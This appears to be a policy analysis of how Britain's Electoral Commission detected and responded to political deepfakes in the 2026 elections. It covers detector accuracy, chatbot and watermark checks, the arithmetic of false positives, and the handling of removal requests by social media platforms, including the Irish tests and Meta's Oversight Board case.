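| Gris and colleagues | 38,000 clips of political speech | 0.69 | Not tested |
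| Cakiroglu and colleagues | 13,432 clips of political video | 0.78 | Not tested |

The weakest detector in the CivicBench test had an AUC of 0.448, worse than guessing. The researchers had set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of genuine video, but the published detectors flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of genuine political footage. A supplier's promised false positive rate may therefore not hold on different material, and the Commission would need to measure it again on British political clips.

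The CivicBench team's new detector reached an AUC of 0.941 without training on any of the test clips, though it still flagged about 8% of real footage. The test covers fully generated video, so it gives little evidence of how well the detector handles lip-sync edits or face swaps.

The figures in the table are a reason not to assume that the pilot's detector was highly accurate, especially for video. They don't measure that detector's performance, though, and a commercial tool from spring 2026 could well be better than anything in the table.

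### Why accuracy drops

Much of the evidence a detector uses is fine detail that viewers don't notice. Platforms shrink and compress uploads to save space, which removes some of that detail and adds new patterns. Most videos in the political collection that Lin and colleagues used had a resolution below 720p, the lowest that usually counts as high definition. Re-recording has a similar effect. If someone films a television or holds a phone to a loudspeaker, the copy picks up the second device's faults and the room's echo.

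Genuine clips go through all of this too. In the Brazilian study, the best detector classified 19% of genuine speech as fake after the researchers converted it to MP3 and back, and 95% after they did the same with OGG. It classified 42% of the original recordings as fake, more than the MP3 versions, although the samples were not the same. It seems that a file's format can affect its score as much as its content does.

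The detector did even worse on cleaned-up audio, classifying 99% of genuine speeches as fake after the researchers ran them through one AI noise-removal tool. The politicians had said every word, although the detector was right in the sense that AI had altered the audio. A campaign volunteer who removes wind noise from a doorstep video could trigger the same error, and an analyst would have to recognise it.

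Detectors can also miss fakes from new generators, because they learn the traces left by the generators that produced their training clips, and a new generator may not leave the same traces. The best detector in the Brazilian study caught every fake from some programs but only 48% from another. Lin and colleagues also tested three detectors from a US defence research programme that had ended some time earlier. All three did poorly, and the researchers concluded that a detector only a few years old can be largely obsolete.

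Some laboratory results overstated how well detectors worked, because the detectors had learned shortcuts. If all the fakes in a training set start with a slightly longer silence than the real recordings, a detector can score almost perfectly by measuring that silence. Gris and colleagues cite earlier work that found detectors relying on silence and on how heavily a file was compressed.

The audio detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were also about 7% less accurate on speech in other languages than on English, even after retraining. This gap is modest, but it is an average across dozens of languages, and developers have probably trained on very little Welsh. The Commission would want a separate test on Welsh speech for a Senedd election.

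Regular retraining is the usual remedy. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the free detectors on part of their collection, the best reached 75% accuracy on video and 86% on audio, close to the commercial tools. They suspected that the commercial tools did better mostly because they had better training data. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system designed for constant updating. In an election, though, the fakes needed for retraining may appear only in the last few days.

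### The government's tests

ACE had run into the data problem two years before the pilot. In late 2023, a Home Office official suggested a public competition to the unit, according to ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024). Workshops with policy advisers, companies and academics produced five problems to solve, which the organisers announced in May 2024.

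The competitors had eight weeks and access to a platform with about two million real and synthetic files. They submitted 17 entries. In July, six teams demonstrated their entries to more than 200 people in London. The six included IBM, the University of Southampton and Oxford Wave Research, a company that specialises in audio.

A later government case study, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, says that solutions from four of the teams went on to benchmark tests and trials with users. Some were existing products and others were early prototypes, and their intended uses included work on disinformation and audio. The case study does not give detection rates. The organisers concluded that test files more like those in real operations would have helped.

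ACE acted on that in its next project, for the government's defence laboratory. To test a detection tool called EVITA, it built a smaller, reusable "gold standard" dataset and a repeatable way of testing. An election regulator would want this sort of preparation, provided the dataset contains political speech.

The competition returned in January 2026. CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* describes benchmark tests followed by a live event, which Microsoft hosted. In February, the government news story *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* reported that the scenarios included election security and that some of the clips were only partly manipulated. The organisers therefore tried out election material about three months before the pilot began.

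The government has not published the scores from either competition, or results from the wider testing programme it announced in February. It may have good reasons to withhold details that would help people avoid detection, but publishing overall true and false positive rates would give them little help. The public would learn much more from those rates than from the number of people who attended.

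### Asking a chatbot

A candidate or voter who sees a suspicious clip may ask an AI chatbot whether it is real. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested whether that works. Its researchers used AI tools to make false election material, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a fake government memo. They then gave this material to popular chatbots and asked whether it was authentic.

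Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even items they had made themselves. The same chatbots did well with text. All six tested this way refused to endorse false claims about elections, though they made some factual errors.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the chatbot model GPT-5 beat every specialist tool they tested on political video, with an AUC of 0.85. The most likely explanation is that their clips were known deepfakes that journalists had already exposed. Lin and colleagues point out that commercial chatbots can search the web for evidence. The Brennan Center's fakes were new, so there was no coverage to find. The Commission hopes to catch similarly new deepfakes, such as one posted an hour ago.

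Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims, and several gave misinformation both before and after the charity had published corrections.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Detection software analyses how a clip looks or sounds to infer how it was made. Provenance data and watermarks record that information when a device or program creates the file.

Provenance data is a record attached to a file. A camera or editing program records where the file came from and what changes it made, and adds a digital signature that no longer matches if someone later alters the file. The main industry standard comes from a coalition called C2PA. A watermark is a mark in the picture or sound itself, either a visible label or a faint pattern that only matching software can find.

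A valid signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the speaker is telling the truth or the caption is fair. A watermark shows that a particular company's generator made or altered the file, which is stronger evidence than a high confidence score. But a missing signature or watermark proves very little. Most genuine recordings have neither, platforms often strip attached data from uploads, and Cakiroglu and colleagues chose their eight generators partly because freely available ones don't mark their output. Lin and colleagues warn that labelling schemes may lead people to trust unlabelled content.

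California began requiring such marks on 2 August 2026. Large AI developers must embed a machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and offer the public a tool that checks for it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the larger plan is to label all AI-generated content as fake and much real content as real, and to show those labels prominently online.

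The news site Indicator examined thirteen companies in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, and Compliance Week reported from that investigation that several platforms still had no detection tool. The Brennan Center repeated its image test after the law took effect, and the chatbots failed again. Ahmed (2026) explains in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most of them were not looking for the labels. By October, Google's Gemini had also stopped adding the visible watermark it had put on its images in the spring.

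The Californian tools could still be useful in Britain, because the biggest generators are the same in both places. An analyst could run a suspicious clip through each company's checker. A match from any of them would show that AI was involved, but without one the analyst still would not know. The Commission has not said whether the pilot checked for watermarks or provenance data.

Campaigns can also mark their own material. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US campaign group, urges them to mark all genuine press releases, videos and images. A national party could manage this easily. It is less realistic for thousands of council candidates filming on their phones, and it doesn't help with a secretly recorded remark, which would have no party's signature whether real or fake.

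None of these methods is failsafe, as the government also said in the debate that Mortimer reported, but the Commission relies on them more for some fakes than for others. Official records can expose a fake withdrawal announcement whatever score the detector gives. For an audio clip of a candidate apparently making a racist remark in private, there may be no official record or watermark to check. The analyst then has to rely much more on the confidence score, with less evidence to test it against.

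## Human review and what the pilot's figures show

Software flagged 147 items during the pilot, and Commission staff then had to decide what each one was and whether it mattered. Ball reports that Rangarajan called this "not a terribly pleasant job in some cases", so some of the material was probably abusive.

### Five decisions about a clip

The Commission does not appear to have published its review procedure, but its targets and the responses open to it imply five decisions.

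1. Is the clip fake? Signs of AI are not enough to settle this, because noise-removal software alters a genuine speech without changing a word of it.

2. Does it mislead? An obvious joke or a clearly labelled reconstruction may fool nobody.

3. Whom does it harm? A false withdrawal announcement harms voters as well as the candidate. A sexual deepfake may deceive no one and still do the candidate serious harm.

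4. How far has it spread? Views, shares and copies on other platforms are the obvious measures, but an hour-old clip can have few views and still be spreading fast.

5. Should the Commission act, and how? At launch, the Electoral Commission said it could refer content that "raises serious concerns", a phrase it did not define.

The Commission explained one such decision during the campaign. Full Fact's *Glasgow candidate’s ‘illustrative’ AI campaign videos don’t show real events* reports that the charity sent the Commission AI-generated videos of a candidate in Glasgow Southside. The Commission replied that the videos fell outside the pilot because each carried the label "illustrative AI scene". A labelled video can therefore show a candidate at a rally that never happened and still fall outside the pilot. This rule is sensible and quick to apply, but, as with satire, a repost without the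 label would need a new decision.

Analysts did not have to find out who made a clip. Rangarajan described the Commission's approach as "perpetrator neutral", because tracing the maker usually takes weeks or months. This saves time but makes intent hard to judge. The launch announcement covers deepfakes "intended to mislead" voters, and an analyst who doesn't know who made a clip can only infer the intention from the clip and its caption.

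### Checking whether a clip is real

Suppose the software flags a video in which a council candidate seems to mock disabled residents. Fact-checkers would usually start by running still frames through an image search to look for an earlier version. If they find a longer recording with the same clothes, the same room and different words, the analyst can settle the matter in minutes. A search that finds nothing proves little, because a fully generated video has no original and a genuine secret recording may exist in only one copy.

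The analyst can also ask the candidate, though how much the answer is worth depends on the claim. When a fake video showed the MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, a case that Mortimer describes, Freeman's own word was close to conclusive, because nobody can defect without deciding to. A denial of an offensive remark is much weaker evidence, since a candidate who did say it has a strong reason to call the clip a deepfake. It helps to ask for details the analyst can check, such as who else was in the room or whether anyone else was filming.

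The analyst can compare a suspect clip with known recordings of the candidate, such as council webcasts and campaign videos, to check how they pronounce local place names, where they pause and which phrases they overuse. A clear mismatch can expose a crude voice clone, but a close match doesn't show that the clip is real, because a good clone also sounds like the candidate.

Reviewers need none of these checks to rule out a formal withdrawal after the deadline, which falls some weeks before polling day. British candidates cannot formally withdraw after that, and their names stay on the ballot paper whatever they announce. The candidate might still have stopped campaigning or endorsed a rival, so someone should phone to ask.

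Rangarajan told Eichler that the technology "supports our judgement, it doesn't replace it". For that to be true, analysts need evidence other than the confidence score. Someone who has just seen a score of 0.97 may hear an ordinary echo as a sign of AI. To guard against this, a second analyst could judge the clip without seeing the score, which is feasible for 147 items. The Commission has not said whether it did this.

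### The cost of calling a real clip fake

A false positive from the software takes an analyst a few minutes to review. It becomes dangerous only if the analyst also mistakes the content for a deepfake and the Commission acts on that mistake.

If the Commission announced that a genuine recording was fake, voters would lose accurate information about someone they might elect, and whoever shared the recording would look like a liar. A retraction after polling day would come too late to help, and people would trust the Commission's next correction less, even if it was right. The Online Information Advisory Committee points out that freedom of expression in UK law includes the freedom to receive ideas as well as to share them, so the loss to voters matters too.

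Waiting for certainty is also harmful, because a deepfake keeps spreading in the meantime. More serious responses should require stronger evidence. Telling a candidate that a suspicious clip is circulating does little harm if the clip turns out to be genuine, so modest evidence should be enough. A public statement that the clip is fake, or a request to remove it, needs far stronger evidence.

If a video wrongly says that polls close early, the Commission can tell voters that polls are open until 10pm without ruling on whether the video is a deepfake or an honest mistake. It cannot respond this way to a clip of someone making an offensive remark.

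### From three million posts to ten referrals

Rangarajan gave the pilot's totals in October.

| Stage | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Posts analysed | About 3,000,000 | |
| Items flagged | 147 | One in about 20,400 posts |
| Items referred | 10 | One in 300,000 posts, or 6.8% of flagged items |

The 6.8% is the share of flagged items that analysts referred, not the detector's accuracy. The detector estimates whether a clip is fake, while the analysts referred only those that Rangarajan called "really quite misleading". The other 137 items weren't necessarily mistakes, because a flagged item could be a real deepfake and still be harmless. In Full Fact's own collection of AI-made and AI-altered misinformation, more than half the items had little or no potential for harm.

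Some of the 137 were presumably genuine clips. Others may have been satire, labelled campaign videos, fakes of people who were not standing, or deepfakes that hardly anyone had seen. If all ten referred items were deepfakes, then between ten and all 147 of the flagged items were. The tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, could therefore be anywhere from 6.8% to 100%. The Commission could narrow that range by publishing how many flagged items analysts judged to be fake.

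The ten referrals are not a full count of the Commission's responses. The Commission could also have warned a candidate about a clip without referring it to anyone, and it has not published a total for warnings. Rangarajan said the referrals went to social media companies or the police, but did not say how many went to each.

### Why 147 flags is surprisingly few

When deepfakes are rare, even a good detector produces far more false positives than correct flags. Suppose that 300 of the three million posts, or one in 10,000, contain a deepfake. The detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would then correctly flag 270 posts and wrongly flag about 30,000.

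- Correct flags: 90% of 300 = 270
- False positives: 1% of 2,999,700 = about 30,000
- Precision: 270 ÷ 30,267 = about 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, although the detector is right about 99% of the time. At ten minutes per item, analysts would need about 5,000 hours to check every flag, which is full-time work for about 13 people from the launch in mid-April to the end of June. Checking 147 items at the same speed would take about 25 hours.

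Even if all 147 flags in the pilot were false positives, the software wrongly flagged only about 0.005% of posts, or 1/200 of the 1% rate assumed in the example above. The research detectors in the previous section wrongly flagged at least 8% of genuine political video. At 8%, they would have wrongly flagged about 240,000 of three million clips.

Part of the explanation is probably that most posts didn't need a confidence score. Many social media posts contain only text or a link, and many videos show no candidate, so the system may have filtered these out first. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would produce 147 false positives from about 14,700 genuine clips. So either the detector scored fewer than about 15,000 genuine clips, which is half a percent of the posts, or its false positive rate was below 1%.

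The system could also have reduced the count by grouping identical copies. Rangarajan spoke of three million "posts" but 147 "bits of content". If copies were grouped, one flagged item might represent hundreds of posts, and the rate of one in 20,400 would be a ratio of grouped items to individual posts.

The other likely explanation is a very high threshold, which could let many deepfakes through. A rough estimate assumes that the scores of real and fake clips follow two bell curves of the same width, and that the detector has an AUC of 0.96, the best result among the published tests in the previous section. On those assumptions, if the detector scored all three million posts and wrongly flagged only one in 20,400, it would catch about 8% of deepfakes. If an earlier filter left it with so few clips that a 1% false positive rate was acceptable, it would catch about 56%.

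Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so these percentages are only a guide. But they show why it matters how the Commission got down to 147. A filter that removes text posts and holiday videos loses few deepfakes, while a very high threshold misses most of them. Either method, or a mixture of the two, could have produced the total of 147.

### Estimating what the system missed

Nobody knows how many deepfakes the pilot missed, because analysts reviewed only flagged items. Checking the rest would mean looking at almost three million posts.

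Checking a random sample of unflagged posts is a poor way to estimate how many deepfakes were missed, because deepfakes are so rare. Suppose analysts check 3,000 unflagged posts and find no deepfakes. If a share p of all unflagged posts are deepfakes, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The analysts could therefore be 95% confident that no more than about one unflagged post in 1,000 was a deepfake, but three million such posts could still include up to about 3,000 deepfakes.

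Checking the sample would take 500 hours at ten minutes per post. If there were 300 missed deepfakes, there would still be a 74% chance that the sample contained none of them. Lowering the upper limit from 3,000 to 300 would require a sample of 30,000 posts, as much work as checking all the false positives in the earlier example.

Planted test items give a better estimate for less work. Testers make deepfakes of the kind the Commission worries about and feed them into the system alongside real posts, without publishing them. If the system flags 150 out of 200, it catches about 75%, give or take six percentage points. If analysts have confirmed 60 deepfakes among the flagged real posts, the likely total is 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80, of which the system missed 20.

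Planting fakes to test the system works only if they resemble the real ones. Clean, high-resolution fakes from last year's generators would make the system look better than it is, so testers should compress some, re-record others and include Welsh speech. They should plant genuine clips too, to find out how often analysts wrongly call one a deepfake.

In **sampling by score**, analysts check a large share of the posts that scored just below the threshold and a small share of the rest, because a missed deepfake is more likely to have scored just below the threshold than near zero. The following invented example uses a threshold of 0.9 and 3,000 checks in total.

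| Confidence score | Unflagged posts | Posts checked | Deepfakes found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 2,000 | 500 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Below 0.4 | 2,948,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 5,900 |

An ordinary random sample of the same size would probably have included none of the roughly 70 deepfakes in the top two rows. The bottom row is still a problem because it contains so many posts that even a tiny share of fakes would add up to thousands. Planting deepfakes can help. If testers planted 300 and none scored below 0.4, then probably no more than 1% of similar deepfakes do, and the bottom row would contain very few.

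Neither method can find posts that the system never collected. To find those, the Commission would need a list of deepfakes from another source, such as the tip line that Full Fact ran for readers. Suppose readers reported 12 deepfakes and the Commission's system had found six of them. That suggests the system finds about half of what circulates, so if it found 30 deepfakes in total, there were probably about 60. Estimates like this tend to be too low, because a widely shared clip is likely to appear on both lists and an obscure one on neither.

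The Commission has not said whether it used any of these methods. Planted items would be the easiest to add next time, and testers could use them months before an election.

### Were deepfakes widespread?

Soon after the votes were counted, the Electoral Commission reported in its *Post count statement* (2026) that there had been no significant deepfakes in the Scottish Parliament election, and promised a full report in the autumn. According to Lowther's summary, the Commission concluded in its September report on the English elections that the pilot had found no evidence of widespread political deepfakes. It published its research on the Welsh election the same month. Betteley (2026), in *Over half of Senedd candidates experienced abuse during election campaign*, reports that 12% of people saw deepfake material, slightly more than the one in ten that Lowther gives for England.

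These findings fit the October totals reasonably well. Ten misleading items in three million posts is not many, and Rangarajan said they "didn't really have a giant effect", which is consistent with seeing no significant deepfakes. The surveys don't contradict this, because thousands of people can see the same clip, and respondents may have counted fakes the pilot wasn't looking for.

However, the totals can't be matched to the separate reports because Rangarajan gave one figure for the whole pilot. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how many of the 147 items came from Wales or whether any were in Welsh. The totals also appear to come only from Rangarajan's spoken remarks.

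Deepfakes were probably not widespread, at least among the posts the system collected. This is a stronger claim than "no evidence that deepfakes were widespread", which could be true even if the system had missed nearly all of them. If the system caught 56% of seriously misleading deepfakes, the ten it found imply a total of about 18. If it caught only 8%, the total would be about 125, which is still only one in every 24,000 posts. There could have been 3,000 only if the system missed more than 99% of them.

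That could happen if a new generator produced fakes that the detector almost always missed, but candidates, journalists or fact-checkers would very likely have noticed some of the 3,000 by polling day. This reasoning is much weaker for residents' groups and private chats, which the system did not search and where few outsiders would have noticed a fake.

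## Asking social media platforms to remove a deepfake

Once an analyst has judged a clip to be a harmful deepfake, the Commission can ask the platform hosting it to remove it. A good request gives the link, explains why the clip is false, and names the law or platform rule it breaks. The platform then decides whether to delete the clip, block it in one country, label it, show it to fewer people, ban the account or do nothing.

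Rangarajan told MPs in January 2026 that the Commission was "a trusted flagger" or had other arrangements with the companies (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Disinformation Diplomacy*, 2026). Platforms generally review a trusted flagger's reports before those from ordinary users, but they don't have to agree with them. The Commission had already made requests of this kind before the 2024 general election. Rangarajan recalled that one company had declared the election over and named a winner.

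If a platform refuses, the Commission can send more evidence, correct the falsehood in public, help the candidate to respond, or embarrass the company. Rangarajan told the MPs that the Commission would "probably report back" on whether platforms removed what it asked them to. It does not appear to have done so for the pilot, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the clips it reported the platforms removed.

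### The rules a request can rest on

A request is more likely to succeed if the clip clearly breaks one of the platform's own rules. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) compiles the rules that the main platforms had for elections and for AI-generated content. O'Brien and Culloty work for EDMO Ireland, the Irish branch of an EU-funded network that studies disinformation.

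| Platform | False claims about an election | Realistic AI fakes of a person |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Bans voter suppression and false claims about candidates' eligibility | Uploader must disclose them; YouTube may add a label, and repeat offenders risk removal |
| Facebook and Instagram | Remove claims likely to interfere with people's ability to take part | May add a label if the risk of deceiving the public is high |
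| TikTok | Bans false claims about how to vote, who can vote or the result | Must carry a label; banned if they mislead on important public matters or harm someone |
| LinkedIn | Bans false content meant to interfere with an election | Banned unless clearly disclosed |

A fake video claiming that voters don't need identification would break a rule on all of these platforms. A fake withdrawal announcement probably would too, because it could put people off voting. TikTok and LinkedIn have rules that seem to cover a cloned voice making an offensive remark, but Facebook may only label it.

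The Commission can also check whether the clip breaks another platform rule. Rangarajan said the Commission would immediately ask platforms to remove threats and incitement to violence, and would also ask them to remove sexualised deepfakes of candidates. Harassment rules are of limited help. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults but does not extend that protection to adult public figures.

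### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and to remove such content swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Foreign interference is one of the offences that platforms must take steps to prevent, so the Act can cover a deepfake made for a hostile state. But a platform has to treat a post as illegal only if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including what the person intended. A platform rarely has such grounds for an anonymous clip posted an hour earlier.

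The Act does not require platforms to remove false election content that is lawful. However, the largest services, once Ofcom has listed them, must apply their own terms consistently. If such a service promises to delete false claims about voting, it needs systems that do so. It must also consider the importance of free political debate when it decides what to remove. Ofcom regulates these systems but does not rule on individual posts.

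Emily Darlington's complaint that the Act does not cover elections is therefore broadly right for lawful falsehoods. At the January hearing, Darlington described 73 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 6,000 videos since the previous May. The videos combined real news footage with AI-generated audio to announce policies that Keir Starmer's government did not have. Rangarajan said that the Commission could not get such material taken down and, when asked whose job it was, replied, "I do not think it is anyone's job at the moment." Rangarajan attributed this partly to Britain's long tradition of free political speech, which includes a right to be wrong and even to make things up. Laws against foreign interference might apply if another state was behind the accounts, but the security agencies would have to deal with that.

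### A test in Ireland

The best evidence on how platforms respond to removal requests comes from Ireland's presidential election in October 2025. EDMO Ireland reported posts through the Rapid Response System, a priority channel that companies set up during elections under a voluntary EU code on disinformation. Microsoft (for LinkedIn), Meta, Google (for YouTube) and TikTok took part, but X had left the code in 2023 and did not. EDMO Ireland's *New report examines if tech companies acted* (2026) explains that the companies had committed to the channel but did not have to act on any particular report.

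Over about five weeks, the researchers searched for election content with monitoring software and took tips from fact-checkers and civil society groups. They compared each item with the platform's terms and reported it only if they thought it broke those terms. An analyst with forensic training checked suspected AI content first.

Platforms acted on 87 of the 177 reported items, or 49%. The rate is this high partly because 49 of the 87 were photos or videos of ballot papers, which are illegal to share in Ireland before the polls close, and platforms removed or blocked every one. Without the ballot papers, the overall rate falls to 30%, and Instagram drops from first place to third.

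| Platform | Items acted on | Excluding illegal ballot images | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 22 of 37 (59%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 8 hours (Meta as a whole) |
| TikTok | 27 of 50 (54%) | 20 of 43 (47%) | 6 hours |
| YouTube | 14 of 29 (48%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | Not given |
| Facebook | 24 of 54 (44%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 8 hours (Meta as a whole) |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 7 (0%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | About 20 hours |

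The response times also need careful interpretation, because Meta replied quickly but refused nearly all requests except those about the ballot papers. Many items stayed up for days across the platforms.

Platforms acted on only 13 of the 85 items of electoral disinformation, and 12 of those were on TikTok. YouTube took no action on the 13 items on its own platform, nine of which came from accounts earning money from their videos. Meta left up six versions of a false story that quoted a High Court judge questioning the nomination rules, although the researchers had sent it a fact check showing that the quote was invented. The fact check was by the organisation that checks facts for Meta in Ireland.

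Platforms acted on 13 of the 26 AI-generated items. YouTube acted on eight out of nine and TikTok on five out of ten, while Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn did nothing about the seven they received. YouTube labelled seven videos but left them up, and the label disappears if someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. In the eighth case, a fake video of Catherine Connolly withdrawing, it closed the account behind the video. TikTok deleted the five it acted on. In total, only about six of the 26 items came down, although most were crude enough for a trained viewer to spot.

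Some of the refusals may have been correct, because the researchers judged for themselves which items broke the rules and nobody independent checked their judgements. The platforms also received different items, so their percentages are not a fair comparison. But it is hard to defend how TikTok handled five posts that all claimed the government had banned candidates from running. It removed one, left four up, and could not explain the difference. The research group ISD's *Irish presidential election 2025* also concluded that platforms had failed to enforce their election rules.

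### Would the Commission do better?

The Commission deals with the same companies as EDMO Ireland, under much the same rules, and also has people check a clip before reporting it. In some ways its chances of getting a clip removed look better. Much of what the Irish researchers reported alleged rigged elections or unfair nominations, which platforms' rules cover poorly, while the Commission concentrates on false claims about how to vote or who is standing, which the rules cover fairly well. The Commission is also the official source on these questions, and Parliament would expect an explanation from a platform that ignored it days before a vote.

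A report from an official body does not guarantee removal, though. Twitter found that most of the posts the Counter Disinformation Unit reported did not break its rules, although this may reflect the unit's choice of posts more than how platforms treat officials.

Irish researchers also had legal backing that the Electoral Commission lacks. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the biggest platforms to reduce risks to elections, including from lawful content, and the European Commission chaired the meetings at which the companies explained their decisions. Platforms still did little in Ireland, so they may do even less in Britain. The Irish figures also do not cover X, where much British political argument takes place.

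Platforms would probably act on a fake withdrawal notice or polling date in most cases, but quite often refuse to remove an offensive remark in a candidate's cloned voice. The Irish sample includes too few such cases to estimate a percentage for either.

### The Scottish councillor's video

One request of the second kind concerned a short AI-generated video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, which a Facebook user posted in November 2025. Meta refused to remove it. The case reached the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which reviews Meta's content decisions independently. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes the case.

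The video falsely showed the councillor saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. It looked realistic, although the sound did not quite match her face. The user had put it in an album with a genuine photo that named her and several other women at a protest against the far right. The album had more than 5,000 views.

The councillor and one other person reported the video as harassment. Meta's systems did not send the video to a human reviewer. Both appealed, and again no human reviewed it. The other person then took the case to the Board, which accepted it on 21 May 2026.

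Meta's specialists considered the video only then, and they decided to leave it up without a label. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) gives the reasons. The councillor was a public figure, so the rule on manipulated images did not protect her. The remark was about some refugees, so it did not count as an attack on all of them. As misinformation, the video was unlikely to contribute to imminent violence or disrupt a political process. Meta also thought the video was meant to be funny and was unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* adds that, according to Meta, the video had low engagement, the councillor was not standing for election, and none of the company's "Trusted Partners" had reported it. A report from the Commission might at least have led a person to review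 the video sooner.

On 17 September, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. Most members thought it was hate speech, because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crime. A minority disagreed. They thought the target was the councillor's supposed opinions, and that Meta should be slower to remove political speech.

The Board also considered what should have happened if the video had not been hate speech. Most members would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some wanted a milder label, and others wanted it removed because the harm was serious and Meta rarely applies labels. This question matters more for the Commission than the removal order does, because a candidate whose faked voice insults pensioners or mocks a local charity could not rely on the hate speech rule. On the majority's reasoning, the clip would stay on Facebook.

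The whole process took about ten months, far longer than an election campaign, and four of those months came after the Board had accepted the case. The Board's order to remove the video was binding, but its wider recommendations are not. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across this case and a similar one about a Muslim campaigner, and that Meta had 60 days to respond. The Board wants Meta to use the "high risk" label more widely and to increase penalties for accounts that keep sharing deceptive AI content.

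Several people who commented in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) wanted larger changes. Pavlo Burdiak of Ukraine's Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law argues that Meta should not treat a councillor like a cabinet minister, because a councillor may have no press office or lawyer. Burdiak suggests a separate button for reporting AI fakes of real people, with human review however few views the post has. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism thinks money is the bigger problem. McIntyre found creators in South Asia who earned a living from invented stories about British politics, and warns that new pages will replace the ones Meta removes as long as Meta pays for views.

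### Should the Commission be able to order removal?

The Commission was already asking the government for a takedown power in January 2026. Full Fact and Demos have also called for stronger protections, although this does not mean they support every version of that power.

The Irish results partly support this argument. Platforms removed or blocked all 49 ballot images, which were illegal, but acted on only 38 of the other 128 items, sometimes just by adding a label. Companies evidently act when the law is clear, but the comparison exaggerates the law's effect because anyone can recognise a photo of a ballot paper, whereas a moderator has to work out whether a candidate really said something.

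A formal power could also be more open than the present system. When an official privately asks a company to delete a post, the public may never learn of it, and the person who posted it may be able to complain only to the platform. The law could require the Commission to publish its orders, give reasons and answer to a court. That would address part of Big Brother Watch's objection to the government's old disinformation unit, which passed posts to platforms out of public view.

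Few people seem to have argued publicly against giving the Commission a takedown power, but similar proposals have drawn objections. One is that the Commission could mistake a genuine recording for a deepfake. Ministers rejected a ban on deepfakes of politicians because of doubts about detection, and those doubts also apply to an order to delete one. A platform can currently refuse a mistaken request, but under a takedown power the Commission's mistake would deprive voters of a genuine recording.

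Compulsory removal also raises concerns about political speech. The minority on the Oversight Board wanted a higher threshold for removing such speech, and the Online Information Advisory Committee's warning about overreaction is a stronger argument against compulsory removal than against monitoring. Satire would be especially at risk, since a company facing a fine has little reason to defend it.

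The Commission's independence also looks too insecure for a body with power over political speech. The Elections Act 2022 lets ministers write a strategy and policy statement, which the Commission must take into account if Parliament approves it. Rangarajan told MPs in January that a future government could use the statement to ask the Commission to act in a politically biased way, and that this possibility alone threatened public trust. The Commission would like Parliament to repeal the provision, and Parliament would be wise to do so before giving the Commission a power to delete political videos.

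Appeals would also have to be fast. If the Commission ordered a clip removed on the Tuesday before a Thursday election, the person who posted it would need a ruling by Wednesday. A judge could instead approve each order in advance. This would be quite practical at the pilot's rate of ten referrals between mid-April and the end of June, or about one a week. But referrals would probably cluster just before polling day, and a judge would be no better able than the Commission to tell whether a secret recording was genuine.

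Slow removal also weakens the case for the power. Edward Morello, an MP on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said officials in Romania had shown the committee how they filled in a two-page form, got it signed off and sent it to the platform. This took 24 hours, and they were receiving thousands of cases a day. By the time they asked for a post to come down, it had often reappeared under another name. Ana Revenco, who runs Moldova's centre for countering disinformation, told the same hearing that the effect of blocking accounts afterwards was "almost zero". Those countries faced organised campaigns by a hostile state. A British council candidate is more likely to face a single clip, and removing it early could still make a difference.

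A takedown power would add most for faked remarks, which platforms are more inclined to leave up, but the Commission is also most likely to misjudge these clips. The power would add least for fake candidate withdrawals and false polling dates, which are easy to disprove and already covered by platforms' rules. The safest version would therefore cover only provable falsehoods about the voting process, such as a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn. It would be a useful fallback if a company ignored the Commission, but it would not have helped the Scottish councillor.

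Ireland took a wider approach with a 2022 law that gave its Electoral Commission strong powers to compel social media companies to deal with election disinformation. According to The Journal, the European Commission and a group of companies including Google, Meta and TikTok objected that the law went further than EU rules, and the Irish government put it on hold. The Irish Examiner's *Electoral disinformation powers unlikely to be in place for presidential election* reported that the delay worried security agencies. Britain is outside the EU, so the European Commission could not block a similar law here, but the companies would presumably object again.

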